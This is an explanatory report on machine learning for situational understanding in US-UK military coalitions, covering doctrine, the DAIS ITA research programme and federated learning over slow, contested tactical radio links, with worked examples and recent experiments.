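# Machine learning for situational understanding in military coalitions under limited resources, contested networks and adversarial interference

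## What coalition forces want from machine learning, and where it has to work

A military coalition brings together forces from several nations for a common task, but each nation keeps its own equipment, data and rules on what it may share. Coalition members have to work out what is happening around them, and much of their information comes from sensors such as cameras, microphones and drones. Machine learning, in which software derives its behaviour from examples instead of rules written by a programmer, can sort through this material faster than people can. Coalition forces want it at the tactical edge, the devices and small units farthest forward, where computing power, electricity and connectivity are most limited. Civilian machine learning, by contrast, mostly runs in data centres with plentiful electricity and fast connections. Networks at the tactical edge are also contested, meaning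 that an enemy is jamming, intercepting or attacking them, or trying to get into them.

### Awareness and understanding

Situational awareness is knowing what is present and what is happening, while situational understanding is judging what the situation means and what may follow, including threats and gaps in one's own knowledge. According to the UK Ministry of Defence's doctrine *Understanding and Decision-making* (2016), a commander with situational awareness can identify what has happened and is happening, "but not necessarily why it has happened". In its example, Jenny runs 100 metres in under six seconds, which makes no sense until one learns that she is a cheetah. The doctrine calls knowing why "insight" and anticipating what may happen next "foresight".

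Researchers have mostly worked from the 2010 edition, which defines comprehension as situational awareness plus analysis, and understanding as comprehension plus judgement. *Explainable AI for Intelligence Augmentation in Multi-Domain Operations* (Preece and Cerutti, 2019) quotes these definitions alongside an American one, in which a unit applies analysis and judgement to its situational awareness and draws conclusions about threats, opportunities and gaps in its information.

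The two definitions have slightly different requirements. *Cognitive Computing for Coalition Situational Understanding* (Preece, Cerutti and colleagues, 2017) compared them with human-factors researcher Mica Endsley's three levels of awareness: perceiving the elements of a situation, comprehending them, and projecting them into the future. The American definition is usually placed at the second level. The British one is closer to the third because it includes foresight, so software that meets it has to predict.

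*A Systems Approach to Achieving the Benefits of Artificial Intelligence* (Pearson, Jolley and Evans, 2018) cites Army-sponsored research suggesting that understanding, as the doctrine codifies it, is unachievable. Staff officers will almost certainly never comprehend a whole situation, but they can interpret certain events at a given moment or try to predict a particular change. This less ambitious target is closer to what researchers have built.

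### From sensors to predictions

In a hypothetical example, three allies are watching a town. British troops have cameras around the market in the west, American troops have microphones on the rooftops, and the invented country of Kish has cameras on the road east to the bridge. *Federated Learning for Coalition Operations* (Verma, Calo and colleagues, 2019) uses Kish in its own examples. A British camera films a van stopping at the market. A minute later the American microphones pick up a bang, and soon afterwards a Kish camera films people running, so no single nation has recorded the whole event.

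Preece and colleagues proposed a model with four layers for putting such fragments together.

| Layer | What happens there | In the town |
|---|---|---|
| Data sources | Sensors and people collect raw material | Video, sound, a patrol's written note |
| Information representation | Models turn raw material into named things and the relations between them | "Van, stationary"; "explosion"; "crowd, running" |
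| Information fusion | Software combines these into one estimate of the present | An explosion beside the van, people fleeing east |
| Prediction and reasoning | Software and people work out what may follow | The crowd will reach the bridge in four minutes and block it |

Any partner may supply equipment or software at any layer. British video might pass through an American classifier, and a computer belonging to Kish might fuse the result with other data. The officer who reads the final warning therefore relies on parts that another nation built and tested, perhaps to a different standard.

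Information also travels down. Once the top layer predicts trouble at the bridge, the system can turn a Kish camera towards it or adjust the settings of the models below. Each layer also has to pass up its uncertainty with its conclusions, because an officer who receives only the finished story will take it for fact even when it is as likely to be wrong as right. For example, if the van is correctly identified with probability 0.9, the bang with 0.7 and the running crowd with 0.8, and the three errors are independent, then all three are right with probability 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.8, or about 0.5.

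The research papers use these terms more loosely than the doctrine does. Preece and Cerutti say the fusion layer provides "insight", which they equate with situational awareness, but the Ministry of Defence's definition of insight includes why something happened. A fused picture of the town shows where and when the explosion happened, but the top layer or a person has to determine whether it was a bomb or a gas bottle.

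People need the software to explain its conclusions, and they need to be able to tell it things they know. Preece and colleagues call software that allows the second "tellable". If a local officer knows that the town is holding a festival with fireworks, one statement from her should change how the system treats loud bangs, because training a model on thousands of festival recordings would take far too long.

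*An Experimentation Platform for Explainable Coalition Situational Understanding* (Barrett-Powell, Furby and colleagues, 2020) presents a working version of much of this. The software shows a city map, where each camera or microphone can carry its owner's flag. Neural networks, the models behind most recent progress in image and sound recognition, detect simple events, each from a single sensor. Logical rules about time and place then combine several simple events into a complex one. Colours on the map show how strongly the system supports the belief that something important is happening, from red (strong) to blue (not significant).

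The rules save data as well as time. DAIS ITA's *Final Report* (2021) reports that, in trials of this combined approach, the best model trained in a third to a quarter of the usual time and needed up to 100 times fewer annotated examples. Barrett-Powell and colleagues ran their platform on sound and video from live exercises, which shows that the layers can be made to work together, but they had not yet tested whether people make better decisions with it.

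### Training, inference and the learn-infer-act cycle

A machine-learning model is a formula with many adjustable values, called weights. For example, a model that classifies sounds takes a short recording, converted into a list of numbers, and outputs a score for each possible label, such as explosion, firework or slammed door. Before training, the weights are arbitrary, so the scores are useless.

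Training fits the weights to data. A program runs a recording with a known label through the formula and measures how far the output lies from the right answer, a quantity called the loss. It then works out, for each weight, whether a small increase would raise or lower the loss, and moves the weight the other way:

new weight = old weight − η × (rate at which the loss changes with that weight)

Here η is a small number that sets the step size. The program repeats this over the whole collection of recordings, often many times, and the developers then test the model on recordings they had kept out of training.

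Inference means using the trained model on new input. The weights stay fixed, and each recording goes through the formula once. This takes far less computing than training and requires no labels, so a small device can often run a model that it could not have trained. But the model produces scores for any input, so it still labels a sound unlike anything in the training data as an explosion, a firework or a slammed door, sometimes with a high score.

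*Federated Machine Learning for Multi-Domain Operations at the Tactical Edge* (Cirincione and Verma, 2019) places both steps in a larger process of learning, inferring and acting, and Verma and colleagues describe each phase. The learn phase covers collecting and cleaning data, training the model, checking its accuracy and adapting it when more data arrive. In the infer phase, the model turns input into the output the task requires. In the act phase, a person or a machine uses that output to act or make a decision. The outcome is then used to improve the model, and the cycle starts again.

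In the town, a patrol walks to the market and finds a burst gas bottle. Someone attaches the correct label to the American recording, and the next round of training includes it. That label is available only because a patrol went to look and reported back. In combat, many alerts will never be checked, and those that are will tend to come from places soldiers can reach safely, which skews what the model learns next.

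Allies can cooperate in any of the three phases. While learning, they can build a joint model, either by pooling their data or by exchanging model updates instead, which is called federated learning. While inferring, each can run its own model and share the conclusions. While acting, they can tell one another what they are about to do. Verma and colleagues point out that partners who share a model can still disagree, because partners with different sensors feed it different inputs.

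### The case for the tactical edge

The argument for machine learning began with the amount of data. In *Distributed Analytics and Information Science* (2015), Pham, Cirincione and colleagues warned that soldiers at the edge, most of whom would be generalists with no training in data science, could be "deluged in data". The paper came from the two government laboratories that would set up the main research programme. In *Challenges and Characteristics of Intelligent Autonomy for Internet of Battle Things*, Kott (2018) thought it reasonable to expect a million connected devices per square kilometre of a large city. He suspected that human attention would run out before radio capacity did.

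Time was another reason. A report that takes ten minutes to come back from headquarters is useless if a crowd will reach the bridge in four. Preece and Cerutti describe opponents who try to slow the allies' recognition, decisions and actions, and also to split the alliance politically. In AFCEA's *Solving the Hard Science For Future Coalition Forces*, Greg Cirincione of the US Army Research Laboratory contrasts a group of people around a computer at the Pentagon with troops on operations, who have other work to do besides making sense of data.

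In one of Preece and Cerutti's scenarios, a headquarters behind the front has a human staff, while a second headquarters, farther forward where the danger is greater, is staffed only by software "virtual staff officers". Humans still make the key final decisions, so the two sites need a connection, and an enemy will want to jam it just when a decision is due.

Weak links are a reason to process data at the sensors. A modest video stream of one megabit per second produces 7.5 megabytes a minute. A text alert with the type of event, its place, its time and a confidence score fits into about 100 bytes, roughly 1/75,000 the size of a minute of video. A device that can run a model on the spot need only send the alert. Kott does not consider it viable to send the work to a distant data centre, because the enemy will inevitably interfere with the network.

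Coalition partners commonly operate in different areas and cannot always share raw data, as *A Conceptual Architecture for Contractual Data Sharing in a Decentralised Environment* (2019) notes, so each has examples of only part of what the coalition will meet. Sharing raw recordings can also reveal sensitive details of the equipment that made them. Verma and colleagues illustrate the problem of partial data with three sites that measure the same electronic component under different conditions. Each site fits a different curve, and none of the three captures the component's true behaviour.

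They also give a rough condition for when an ally's data are worth having. In the simple learning problem they analyse, the model's precision is about 1 − C·e^(−2Q(1−ν)), where Q is the number of training examples, ν is the share of them that are wrong, and C is a constant that depends on the subject. For a given subject, precision depends only on the number of correct examples, Q(1−ν), so a partner gains whenever pooling increases that number.

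Suppose the British hold 1,000 labelled recordings, of which 950 are correct and 50 are mislabelled. Kish offers 400 new recordings, 100 of them mislabelled. Accepting would give the British 1,250 correctly labelled recordings, so they should accept. But if the 300 correct recordings from Kish duplicate ones the British already have, the British gain nothing and take on 100 errors.

Under the formula, the benefit of sharing shrinks exponentially, so a partner with little data gains a great deal and one with a lot gains very little. This is awkward in an alliance where one member owns most of the sensors. Read literally, the condition would also favour accepting one good example along with ten thousand bad ones, but Verma and colleagues limit it to data with little noise. It also describes only honest mistakes, not data from an ally whose systems the enemy has entered.

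These arguments do not all support the same conclusion. Too much data is a reason to automate, but with good links the automation could run at a headquarters. Urgency and weak links are reasons to run inference on devices in the field. Neither requires the devices to learn there, since they could carry models that engineers trained at home. The reason for learning in the field comes from Cirincione and Verma, who expect rapidly changing, never-before-seen situations in which existing training data soon lose their value. The more often such situations occur, the more of the harder research a coalition needs.

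### The US-UK research alliance, 2016 to 2021

Most of this thinking came out of one programme, the International Technology Alliance in Distributed Analytics and Information Sciences (DAIS ITA). The US Army Research Laboratory and Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory ran it with a consortium led by IBM. Brady (2016), in *Army lab announces new alliance with UK Ministry of Defence*, lists the other members as six American and four British universities, Raytheon BBN, Airbus and BAE Systems. The two countries had begun a similar alliance on network science in May 2006, which had 26 partners, according to Preece in *The International Technology Alliance in Network and Information Sciences*.

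Cardiff University's *International alliance on distributed analytics via artificial intelligence and machine learning* gives the funding as up to $80 million over a planned ten years. DAIS ITA's *Biennial Program Plan 2018* (2018) describes the goal as a "distributed brain", with a part belonging to each coalition member. The parts would coordinate their analysis and use a data centre or mobile network when one was available, but would not depend on a continuous connection. To keep the researchers close to military problems, *DAIS-ITA Scenario* (White, Pierson and colleagues, 2019) describes a fictional operation that moves through countryside and city, with sensors under enemy action and a crowded, contested radio spectrum.

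By its end, the programme had involved about 70 academic and research staff and about 36 doctoral students. Its final report groups the work on artificial intelligence (AI) under several aims. Adaptable AI should adjust quickly and keep learning during an operation. Trusted AI should help users quickly reach an appropriate level of trust, which means showing them both what the system has concluded and what it has no basis for judging. Resilient AI should withstand an enemy's attempts to deceive it. Distributed AI should let partners share data and models despite privacy rules and failing communications. Edge AI dealt with fitting models onto small devices.

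DAIS ITA counted 494 external publications by April 2022, a large output for basic research but a poor measure of usefulness in the field. Defence ministries rate the maturity of technology on a nine-step scale, where nine means proven in operation. The project on recognising patterns of events stood at three to four, and one on planning chains of software services stood at two to three. The programme closed after five years, halfway to the date by which its planners had hoped to build the distributed brain.

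### Doubts from inside the laboratories

Kott worked at the Army Research Laboratory, which ran the American side of the alliance. In 2018 he wrote that machine learning "must experience major advances" before it becomes relevant to a real battlefield. Both sides constantly change their tactics, so there are few examples of the present situation, and hardly any have useful labels. A typical example might be a video in which nearly everything is rubble and irrelevant to the task. Some examples mislead by accident, as when an unsuitable action happens to succeed, and the enemy plants others.

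Electric power is another constraint. Kott observed that AI's successes relied on vast computing resources, while battlefield AI has to run on small sensors, micro-robots and handheld radios. Several machines would have to learn and reason together over intermittent connections, but commercial work on this kind of learning and reasoning had mostly dealt with single machines in harmless surroundings.

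Kott argued from the conditions of war and ran no experiments. His points about power and communication links still hold up because they rest on the limits of batteries and radio. His point about scarce training examples is weaker now, because large models pretrained on huge general datasets can learn many new tasks from a handful of examples. But the most capable of these models are much too big to run on a handheld radio, so the difficulty has partly shifted from data to hardware.

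Pearson and colleagues drew up a similar list from the British side in the same year, and marked every item as an open research question. Combat decisions carry "high regret" if they go wrong, so people must be able to trust and interpret a machine's recommendations. The opponent will try to deceive the system, possibly with AI of its own. Operations run on land, at sea, in the air, in space and in computer networks at once, often in new settings where data are sparse. Edge devices have limited resources and share a congested and contested spectrum. Coalition partners work under different policies and trust one another to different degrees, and Britain also wants to be able to fight alone.

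Those last two wishes conflict, because a model that improves through allies' contributions may stop improving, or go out of date, once Britain has to manage without them. Pearson and colleagues also thought that for many uses away from the front, such as logistics and maintenance, poor access to data, a lack of skilled people and slow procurement held defence back, rather than a lack of computing power. The technical obstacles are most serious at the tactical edge.

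Kott considered the adversary the greatest concern, and an enemy can attack a learning system at four points. Jamming or intrusion can block, delay or alter what partners send one another over the network. False data or false model updates can corrupt the model during training, which is called poisoning. A changed scene or sound at the input can make an intact model give the wrong answer, which is called input deception. An enemy who captures a device can copy its model and data, plant malicious software, or send messages in the owner's name.

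## Training a shared model over weak links, from 2017

Tactical radios are slow even when nobody is jamming them. High-frequency (HF) radio, which reaches beyond the horizon by bouncing signals off the upper atmosphere, carries up to 4.8 kilobits per second (kbit/s) in a standard channel and 120 kbit/s in a channel eight times as wide, according to *Wideband HF Skywave Propagation* (2026). Current Wi-Fi exceeds 600 megabits per second (Mbit/s). For troops on the move at company level and below, *Evolving Military Broadband Wireless Communication Systems* (2024) gives a maximum of 1 Mbit/s in a NATO band between 225 and 400 MHz.

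Military radios can be slower than their rated speed. In *Secure Command, Control and Communications Systems (C3) for Army UxVs*, Rebolo, Grilo and Ribeiro (2025) connected computers through Portuguese army radios in a laboratory, with encryption on and the radios in "robust" mode. They measured 3.8 to 5.0 kbit/s, about half the manufacturer's limit of 10 kbit/s, and a message and its reply took nearly a second. Over Wi-Fi, the same computers reached at least 25 Mbit/s, roughly 5,000 times as much.

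Many tactical radios form mobile ad hoc networks, which have no fixed masts. Each radio sends out short messages, uses the replies to identify which neighbours it can reach, and relays traffic for others. *NATO Narrowband Waveform (NBWF)*, from the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment (FFI), describes a NATO standard for such a network on a single channel, usually 25 kHz wide. The radios have to take turns on the channel, and a message that crosses three links uses about three times as much airtime as one that crosses a single link, because each relay repeats it.

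These networks split and rejoin as people move. Suppose one patrol in the town has the only radio within reach of both the market and the bridge. When the patrol enters a cellar, the network breaks in two. Each half keeps working, but a model both were training now exists in two versions. When the patrol comes back up, the radios first have to set up secure sessions again, which took about 16 seconds per link in the tests by Rebolo and colleagues, compared with 0.3 seconds over Wi-Fi. Then a person or a rule has to reconcile the two models.

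### How long a model takes to send

This example uses a small model of one million 32-bit weights and two illustrative link rates, 16 kbit/s for a narrowband radio and 1 Mbit/s for a good wideband one. In each training round, a node downloads the current model and uploads its own version.

| What crosses the link | Size | At 16 kbit/s | At 1 Mbit/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model, one way | 32 Mbit | 33 minutes | 32 seconds |
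| One minute of video at 2 Mbit/s | 120 Mbit | 2 hours | 2 minutes |
| Fifty rounds, up and down | 3,200 Mbit | 56 hours | 53 minutes |

This is the best case, in which a single node has a dedicated link, with no lost messages and no overhead. If ten nodes share one channel, they upload one after another and the server then broadcasts the result, so each round takes eleven transmissions. At the lower rate, fifty rounds would take almost 13 days.

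Exchanging models saves bandwidth only when the recordings are larger than the models sent. In the table, fifty rounds carry as many bits as 27 minutes of video, so for a camera that has been recording for a week, it makes sense to send models and leave the video where it is. For a small collection of photographs or sound clips, it may be quicker to send the data. The coalition may still prefer to exchange models for secrecy, if a partner refuses to hand over its recordings.

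### Federated averaging

The standard method came from Google, which wanted to learn from what people type and photograph on their phones without collecting it. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, introduced the name federated learning and an algorithm called federated averaging, which they presented at a conference in 2017. Each round works as follows:

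1. A server picks some of the nodes and sends them the current model.
2. Each chosen node trains that model on its own data, often for many steps.
3. Each node sends its changed model back. The data stay where they are.
4. The server averages the models, giving more weight to nodes with more data, and starts again.

Combining the models in this way is called aggregation. For each weight in the model, the server computes

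new weight = (n₁/n)·w₁ + (n₂/n)·w₂ + … + (n_K/n)·w_K

where w_k is the value that node k sent back, n_k is the number of examples at that node, and n is the total across the nodes that took part. Suppose the British have 600 recordings, the Americans 300 and Kish 100, and a certain weight comes back from them as 0.40, 0.60 and 0.90. The new value is 0.6 × 0.40 + 0.3 × 0.60 + 0.1 × 0.90 = 0.51.

All nodes have to begin each round from the same model. McMahan and colleagues trained two networks to recognise handwritten digits, each on a different set of 600 examples. Averaging the networks' weights produced a model much worse than either if they had started from different random weights, but clearly better than both if they had started from the same weights.

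The gain comes from the second step. A simpler scheme, in which every node computes a single adjustment and sends it in immediately, needs many more rounds. McMahan and colleagues spread 60,000 images of digits over 100 simulated clients and counted the rounds needed for 99 per cent accuracy. The simpler scheme took 626 rounds. Training took 20 rounds when each client went through its own data five times in small batches before reporting.

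That result was for shuffled data. The team then sorted the images so that most clients had only two of the ten digits. The same settings now needed 229 rounds, against 483 for the simpler scheme, and another choice of settings needed 1,000. Differences between clients do not always slow training, though. On a task of predicting the next letter in Shakespeare, with each speaking role as a client, federated averaging needed 41 rounds, against 192 when the same text was shuffled evenly across clients. McMahan and colleagues suspect that long local training is especially useful for the few roles that have a lot of lines.

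Google designed the method for phones that are charging and on Wi-Fi, with an upload rate of up to about 8 Mbit/s. In another of the experiments, a model of about a million weights learned to sort small colour photographs into ten classes. It needed 280 rounds to reach 80 per cent accuracy and 2,000 to reach 85 per cent. On a narrowband radio at 16 kbit/s, those rounds would take 13 days and 93 days, even if every client had its own link. The same radio could send all 50,000 training photographs, about 1.2 gigabits, in 21 hours. McMahan and colleagues had recommended federated learning for data that are private or large compared with the model. These photographs are not private, and each client's share of 500 is about 12 megabits, less than half the size of the model.

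### Choosing how often to exchange

When communication is limited, nodes can train longer between exchanges. But if their data differ, long local training makes their models diverge, and averaging does not fully correct this.

A model with a single weight, w, shows why. Suppose the British data give a loss of ½w², which is lowest at w = 0, and an equal amount of Kish data gives 2(w − 10)², which is lowest at w = 10. The Kish curve is steeper, so the sum of the two losses is lowest at w = 8. If both nodes repeatedly take one small step and then average their weights, w moves to 8. If each node instead trains until it reaches its own minimum, they send back 0 and 10, and the average is 5. Every later round starts from 5 and again produces 0 and 10, so the average stays at 5.

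Wang, Tuor and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Federated Learning in Resource Constrained Edge Computing Systems*, worked out how to balance the two costs. The team included researchers from IBM, Imperial College London and the US Army Research Laboratory, and the American and British defence establishments paid for the work. They write τ for the number of local steps between exchanges and T for the total number of local steps at each node. They then ask how far the averaged model can drift from the one that a single computer with all the data would have produced. Their answer is at most

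h(τ) = (δ/β)·((1 + ηβ)^τ − 1) − ηδτ

Here η is the step size from the training rule, β measures how sharply the slope of the loss can change, and δ measures how much the nodes' slopes differ from that of the joint loss. If all nodes have the same data, δ is zero and there is no drift. The drift is also zero when τ = 1, because averaging after every step gives the same result as training in one place. For larger τ the drift grows exponentially.

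The drift then enters a bound on the final model:

loss − lowest possible loss ≤ 1/(2ηφT) + √(1/(4η²φ²T²) + ρh(τ)/(ηφτ)) + ρh(τ)

The constant ρ measures how strongly the loss changes with the weights, and φ depends mainly on how far the training starts from the best model. The terms with T shrink as training continues, but those with h(τ) do not, so with τ above 1 the guarantee never reaches zero, just as the example above stayed at 5. A coalition with unlimited time and bandwidth should therefore exchange after every step.

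With a limited budget it should not. Wang and colleagues let c be the amount of a resource that a local step uses, b the amount an exchange uses and R the total budget. The resource can be time, energy or anything else that runs out. The budget then allows roughly T = Rτ/(cτ + b) steps. On their test equipment, a local step took about 0.013 seconds and an exchange about 0.13 seconds. A budget of 15 seconds then gives the choices below. The last column shows h(τ) in units of δ/β, assuming ηβ = 0.1 for illustration.

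| Local steps per exchange (τ) | Exchanges in 15 seconds | Total local steps (T) | Drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 102 | 102 | 0 |
| 10 | 56 | 560 | 0.59 |
| 50 | 18 | 900 | 111 |

Going from 1 to 10 gives more than five times as much training with modest drift, but going on to 50 adds little training and a lot of drift.

The algorithm chooses τ during training, and only φ has to be set by hand. At each exchange, the nodes report how long their steps took and the gradients of their local losses. The aggregator uses these to estimate b, c, ρ, β and δ, puts the estimates into the bound, and tries whole numbers for τ up to ten times its current value, but no higher than 100. It sends the best value to the nodes with the new model. If the radio link gets slower, b goes up and the nodes train longer between exchanges.

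Wang and colleagues tested this on three Raspberry Pi computers and two laptops connected by Wi-Fi in an office building. They trained three simple kinds of model on these machines, and neural networks in a simulation of five nodes. They varied how the data was divided, from an even random split to giving each node examples of only one label (or a few, where there were more labels than nodes). Averaged over 15 runs, the algorithm came close to the best fixed value of τ in every case, although that value varied. In simulations with 5 to 500 nodes, it did as well as or better than a fixed τ of 10. The neural-network results are useful because the mathematics assumes a loss with a single valley, which neural networks do not have.

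But an exchange in that office took only about as long as ten local steps. At 16 kbit/s, sending a million-weight model both ways takes 4,000 seconds, so even if a local step took a full second, an exchange would take as long as 4,000 of them. When Wang and colleagues simulated slower exchanges, the algorithm generally chose more local steps, until only a few exchanges fitted into the budget. On a narrowband radio, the nodes have to send less data as well as adjust the timing of exchanges.

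### Sending less

Most methods for sending less either shrink the update or replace it with something smaller. For the million-weight model, the savings look like this:

| What a node sends | Size | One way at 16 kbit/s |
|---|---|---|
| All weights at 32 bits | 32 Mbit | 33 minutes |
| All changes, rounded to 8 bits | 8 Mbit | 8 minutes |
| A model pruned to a tenth of its weights | 3.2 Mbit | 3 minutes |
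| The largest 1 per cent of changes | 0.52 Mbit | 33 seconds |
| A summary of 50 recordings | 0.2 Mbit | 13 seconds, once |

**Rounding.** A node can send the change in each weight, rounded to one of 255 levels. *Hierarchical Federated Learning for Unsupervised Waveform Classification over Tactical MANETs* (Thornton and Jakubisin, 2026) does this separately for each block of weights and sets the scale by the largest change in the block. If the largest change is 1.27, the levels are 0.01 apart, and any change smaller than 0.005 becomes zero. Losing these small changes reduces accuracy, especially late in training, when most changes are small.

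**Keeping only the largest changes.** A node that sends only the largest 1 per cent of a million changes sends 10,000 numbers. It must also identify the weight each number belongs to, which takes 20 bits. Each change therefore takes 52 bits instead of 32, so the update shrinks 62-fold rather than 100-fold. If ten nodes each pick a different 1 per cent, the combined update sent back to them covers 10 per cent of the weights and takes over five minutes to send.

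Nodes usually keep the other 99 per cent and add it to the next round's changes, because discarding it would bias the model towards whatever produces large changes. Small but persistent adjustments can then accumulate until they are large enough to send. This loses little accuracy over enough rounds, but when the radio allows only a handful, some of those adjustments are never sent.

**Pruning** removes weights that contribute little, typically those close to zero, and continues training with the rest. Unlike the other methods, it also makes the model faster to run. The nodes have to agree on which weights to keep, and a list with one bit per weight takes about a minute to send at 16 kbit/s. Large networks often have so many spare weights that accuracy drops little at first, but beyond some point it falls steeply. In a coalition, a model pruned on British recordings may also lose weights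 it would need to recognise sounds that only Kish has recorded.

A **coreset** is a summary of a node's data, made by picking a small number of examples and weighting each according to how many others it stands for. In the table, 1,000 recordings have become 50, each described by 128 numbers and a weight. With a good coreset, every model of a given kind is guaranteed to have a loss on the summary within a fraction ε of its loss on the full data. The best model for the summary therefore has at most (1 + ε)/(1 − ε) times the lowest possible loss on the full data. With ε = 0.1, that is at most 22 per cent more.

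Coresets don't need repeated rounds of communication, and the receiver can train several models from the same summary. But their accuracy guarantees exist mostly for simple methods such as clustering and regression, and generally not for deep networks. A coreset also consists of real examples, so a nation that will not share its recordings may not want to share even fifty of them.

**One-shot exchange** lets every node finish training alone and send its model once. Ten nodes on a shared 16 kbit/s channel could do this in under six hours, compared with 13 days for fifty rounds. Averaging the finished models is risky, as the single-weight example showed. McMahan and colleagues note that even with evenly shuffled data and a simple loss, in the worst case the averaged model is no better than one node's own. Keeping the models separate and averaging their outputs is safer, but each device then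 has to store and run all ten.

Now that large pretrained models are common, nodes can also start from one of these. Chen, Hosseinalipour and colleagues (2025), in *Federated Foundation Models in Harsh Wireless Environments*, recommend freezing the model and training only small additions to it. In one version, the nodes learn a correction to a block of 1,000 by 1,000 weights by multiplying a 1,000-by-8 table by an 8-by-1,000 one. Each node then sends 16,000 numbers instead of a million, or about half a megabit, and doesn't have to send the numbers' positions. The correction can only express fairly simple changes to the block, which may not be enough for a kind of sensor the original model wasn't trained on. Every device must also have the large model before the operation starts and be able to run it.

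### Late updates and missing nodes

Most of these methods assume that every node reports on time. In the single-weight example, suppose a node downloads the model when w is 2 and correctly works out that w should go up by 3. By the time its message gets through, the other nodes have moved w to 7.5. Adding 3 gives 10.5, well past the best value of 8.

Missing nodes do less harm if they go missing at random, because the average is then just based on fewer examples. On a battlefield, the losses are rarely random. Troops behind a ridge may be the only ones who have heard a new type of drone, but the ridge also blocks their update. McMahan and colleagues mention a similar civilian problem, in which phones belonging to speakers of American and British English charge at different hours, so a server that trains at one time of day receives updates mostly from one group.

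The server can wait for the slowest node, which may never reply, or go ahead without it. Asynchronous training does away with rounds, and the server applies each update as it arrives. This keeps fast machines busy and suits a network where nodes drop in and out. Wang and colleagues compared synchronous and asynchronous training on their laptops and Raspberry Pis. When the nodes held similar data, asynchronous training did about as well or slightly better. When their data differed, it learned much more slowly, its accuracy jumped up and down, and the final model was worse. The laptops sent many more updates than the Raspberry Pis, so the model came to fit the laptops' data. In a coalition, the model would likewise favour the best-equipped nation's data.

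Hierarchical training places relays between the nodes and the server. Each relay averages the updates from nearby nodes and passes on a single update of the same size. If ten nodes are each two links away from the server, forwarding every update separately takes 20 transmissions, while averaging at a shared relay takes 11. The final result is the same as long as the relay also reports how many examples its average represents. However, one failed transmission from the relay loses all ten nodes' updates, and an enemy who captures the relay can tamper with all of them.

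Peer-to-peer learning has no server. Each node averages its model with those of the neighbours it can reach, trains a little, and repeats. This suits a network that splits, because both halves can keep training and average their models when they reconnect. But information spreads slowly. For example, suppose three nodes in a line, A, B and C, have values of 0, 0 and 9 for one weight. B can reach both others and takes the average of all three values. A and C can reach only B, and each moves a third of the way towards B's value. After one exchange the values are 0, 3 and 6, and after two they are 1, 3 and 5. All three are converging on the average of 3, but A is only a third of the way there.

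Chen and colleagues conclude that a central server usually gives the best model but becomes a bottleneck. They find that peer-to-peer training copes better with failures but can produce a much worse model when links are few or uneven, and that hierarchical training falls in between. A coalition that uses a central server must also decide who owns it. None of the three layouts helps if partners attach different meanings to the same label.

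### Testing the limits in 2026

In *Surviving the Edge*, Mwanje, Obadofin and colleagues (2026) at Carnegie Mellon University Africa looked for the point at which federated learning breaks. They were concerned with African internet connections rather than military networks. They used Flower, a widely used program for federated learning, to train a model to recognise handwritten digits on virtual clients about as powerful as the cheapest Raspberry Pi. They then created artificial network faults by adding delay, discarding packets (the small pieces in which data cross a network) and shutting down clients.

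Network delay slowed training, and at about five seconds one way it stopped training completely. The failure came from connection setup rather than the learning algorithm. Flower communicates over TCP, the internet's standard method for reliable delivery, which opens each connection with a short exchange of messages. At such delays, the operating system timed out before the exchange was complete.

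Packet loss below 30 per cent had no noticeable effect, because TCP resends lost packets. Between 30 and 50 per cent, training time rose by 220 per cent while accuracy fell by only 0.3 per cent. Above 50 per cent, training failed because the buffers that hold packets awaiting confirmation filled up. The system tolerated the loss of clients best. After the team configured Flower to continue with as few as a tenth of its clients, up to 90 per cent could fail without a significant effect on accuracy, although training took 23 per cent longer. However, recognising handwritten digits is an easy task, and losing most of the clients would probably reduce accuracy more if each had trained on different data.

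Federated learning uses a connection in an unusual way, sending a burst of traffic and then leaving a long silence while the nodes train, and TCP's default settings suit neither phase. Changing three of these settings, which control how often a computer retries a connection and how it keeps an idle one open, shortened training at many of the delays tested. Retuning TCP to cope with packet loss had almost no effect.

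Mwanje and colleagues did not test low bandwidth. They calculated that each client needed about 0.24 Mbit/s and judged this too little to matter, but it is about 50 times the rate Rebolo and colleagues got from the Portuguese army radios. The delay on those radios was only about half a second each way, yet attempts to measure TCP over them were inconclusive, possibly because repeated timeouts filled the buffers and ended the sessions. Software built on TCP may therefore fail on such a radio long before the delay reaches the five-second limit.

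Thornton and Jakubisin simulated a military network. Sixteen nodes move around a square 2.5 kilometres across at 1 to 15 metres per second, and their links fade in and out, so a transmission over one link fails about half the time on average. Together the nodes learn to tell two kinds of radio signal apart, one typical of radar and one of communications. Each node trains a neural network to remove noise from the signals it picks up, which requires learning what the signals look like. The nodes have no labels, and the researchers use labels only afterwards to test the result.

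They compared hierarchical training, in which the four best-connected nodes act as relays, with a flat version in which every update travels separately to the server. They also included an ideal network that loses nothing and a single computer holding the same amount of data. The table gives the mean and standard deviation over five runs of 80 rounds each.

| Arrangement | Updates lost | Accuracy | Data sent |
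|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical | 21% | 95.6% ± 1.5 | 3.77 Gbit |
| Flat | 34% | 93.2% ± 5.1 | 4.51 Gbit |
| Ideal network | 0% | 94.0% ± 2.1 | 3.61 Gbit |
| All data in one place | – | 99.3% ± 0.3 | – |

Losing a fifth to a third of all updates did surprisingly little damage. The larger gap was between federated training of any kind and training with all the data in one place, which did four to six percentage points better. Thornton and Jakubisin attribute this gap to differences between the nodes' data. Hierarchical training did slightly better than even the ideal network, but with five runs and this much variation, that could be chance. Its steadier results are stronger evidence in its favor. It saved only a modest amount of data because every node still has to send its update over at least one link, and even the ideal network used only a little less.

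They also tried a harsher setting, in which about three quarters of transmissions over a link failed. They expected that the hierarchical version might do worse, because losing relay messages could mean losing whole groups of updates. It still matched or slightly beat the flat version, but this was a single run.

The simulation leaves out interference between nodes, competition for the channel and any limit on the links' data rate, all of which constrain real radios. Sending 3.77 gigabits in 80 rounds of ten seconds requires about 4.7 Mbit/s across the whole network. If all the nodes shared one channel at 1 Mbit/s, the same training would take about an hour instead of 13 minutes, and at 16 kbit/s it would take 65 hours. By then the nodes would have moved many times, and the signals they were learning to recognise might have changed.

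The nodes also move independently to random destinations, whereas real platoons move together and tend to lose contact together. *The angloval tactical military scenario and experimentation environment* describes a public data set with more realistic movements, produced by a NATO research group. It follows 283 nodes for over four hours through a battalion-sized operation with armoured vehicles, ships and fighting in a city. It records each node's position and how much signal is lost between nodes, so researchers could use it to test whether federated training still works when a hill cuts off an entire company.

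## Corrupted contributions to a shared model, from 2018

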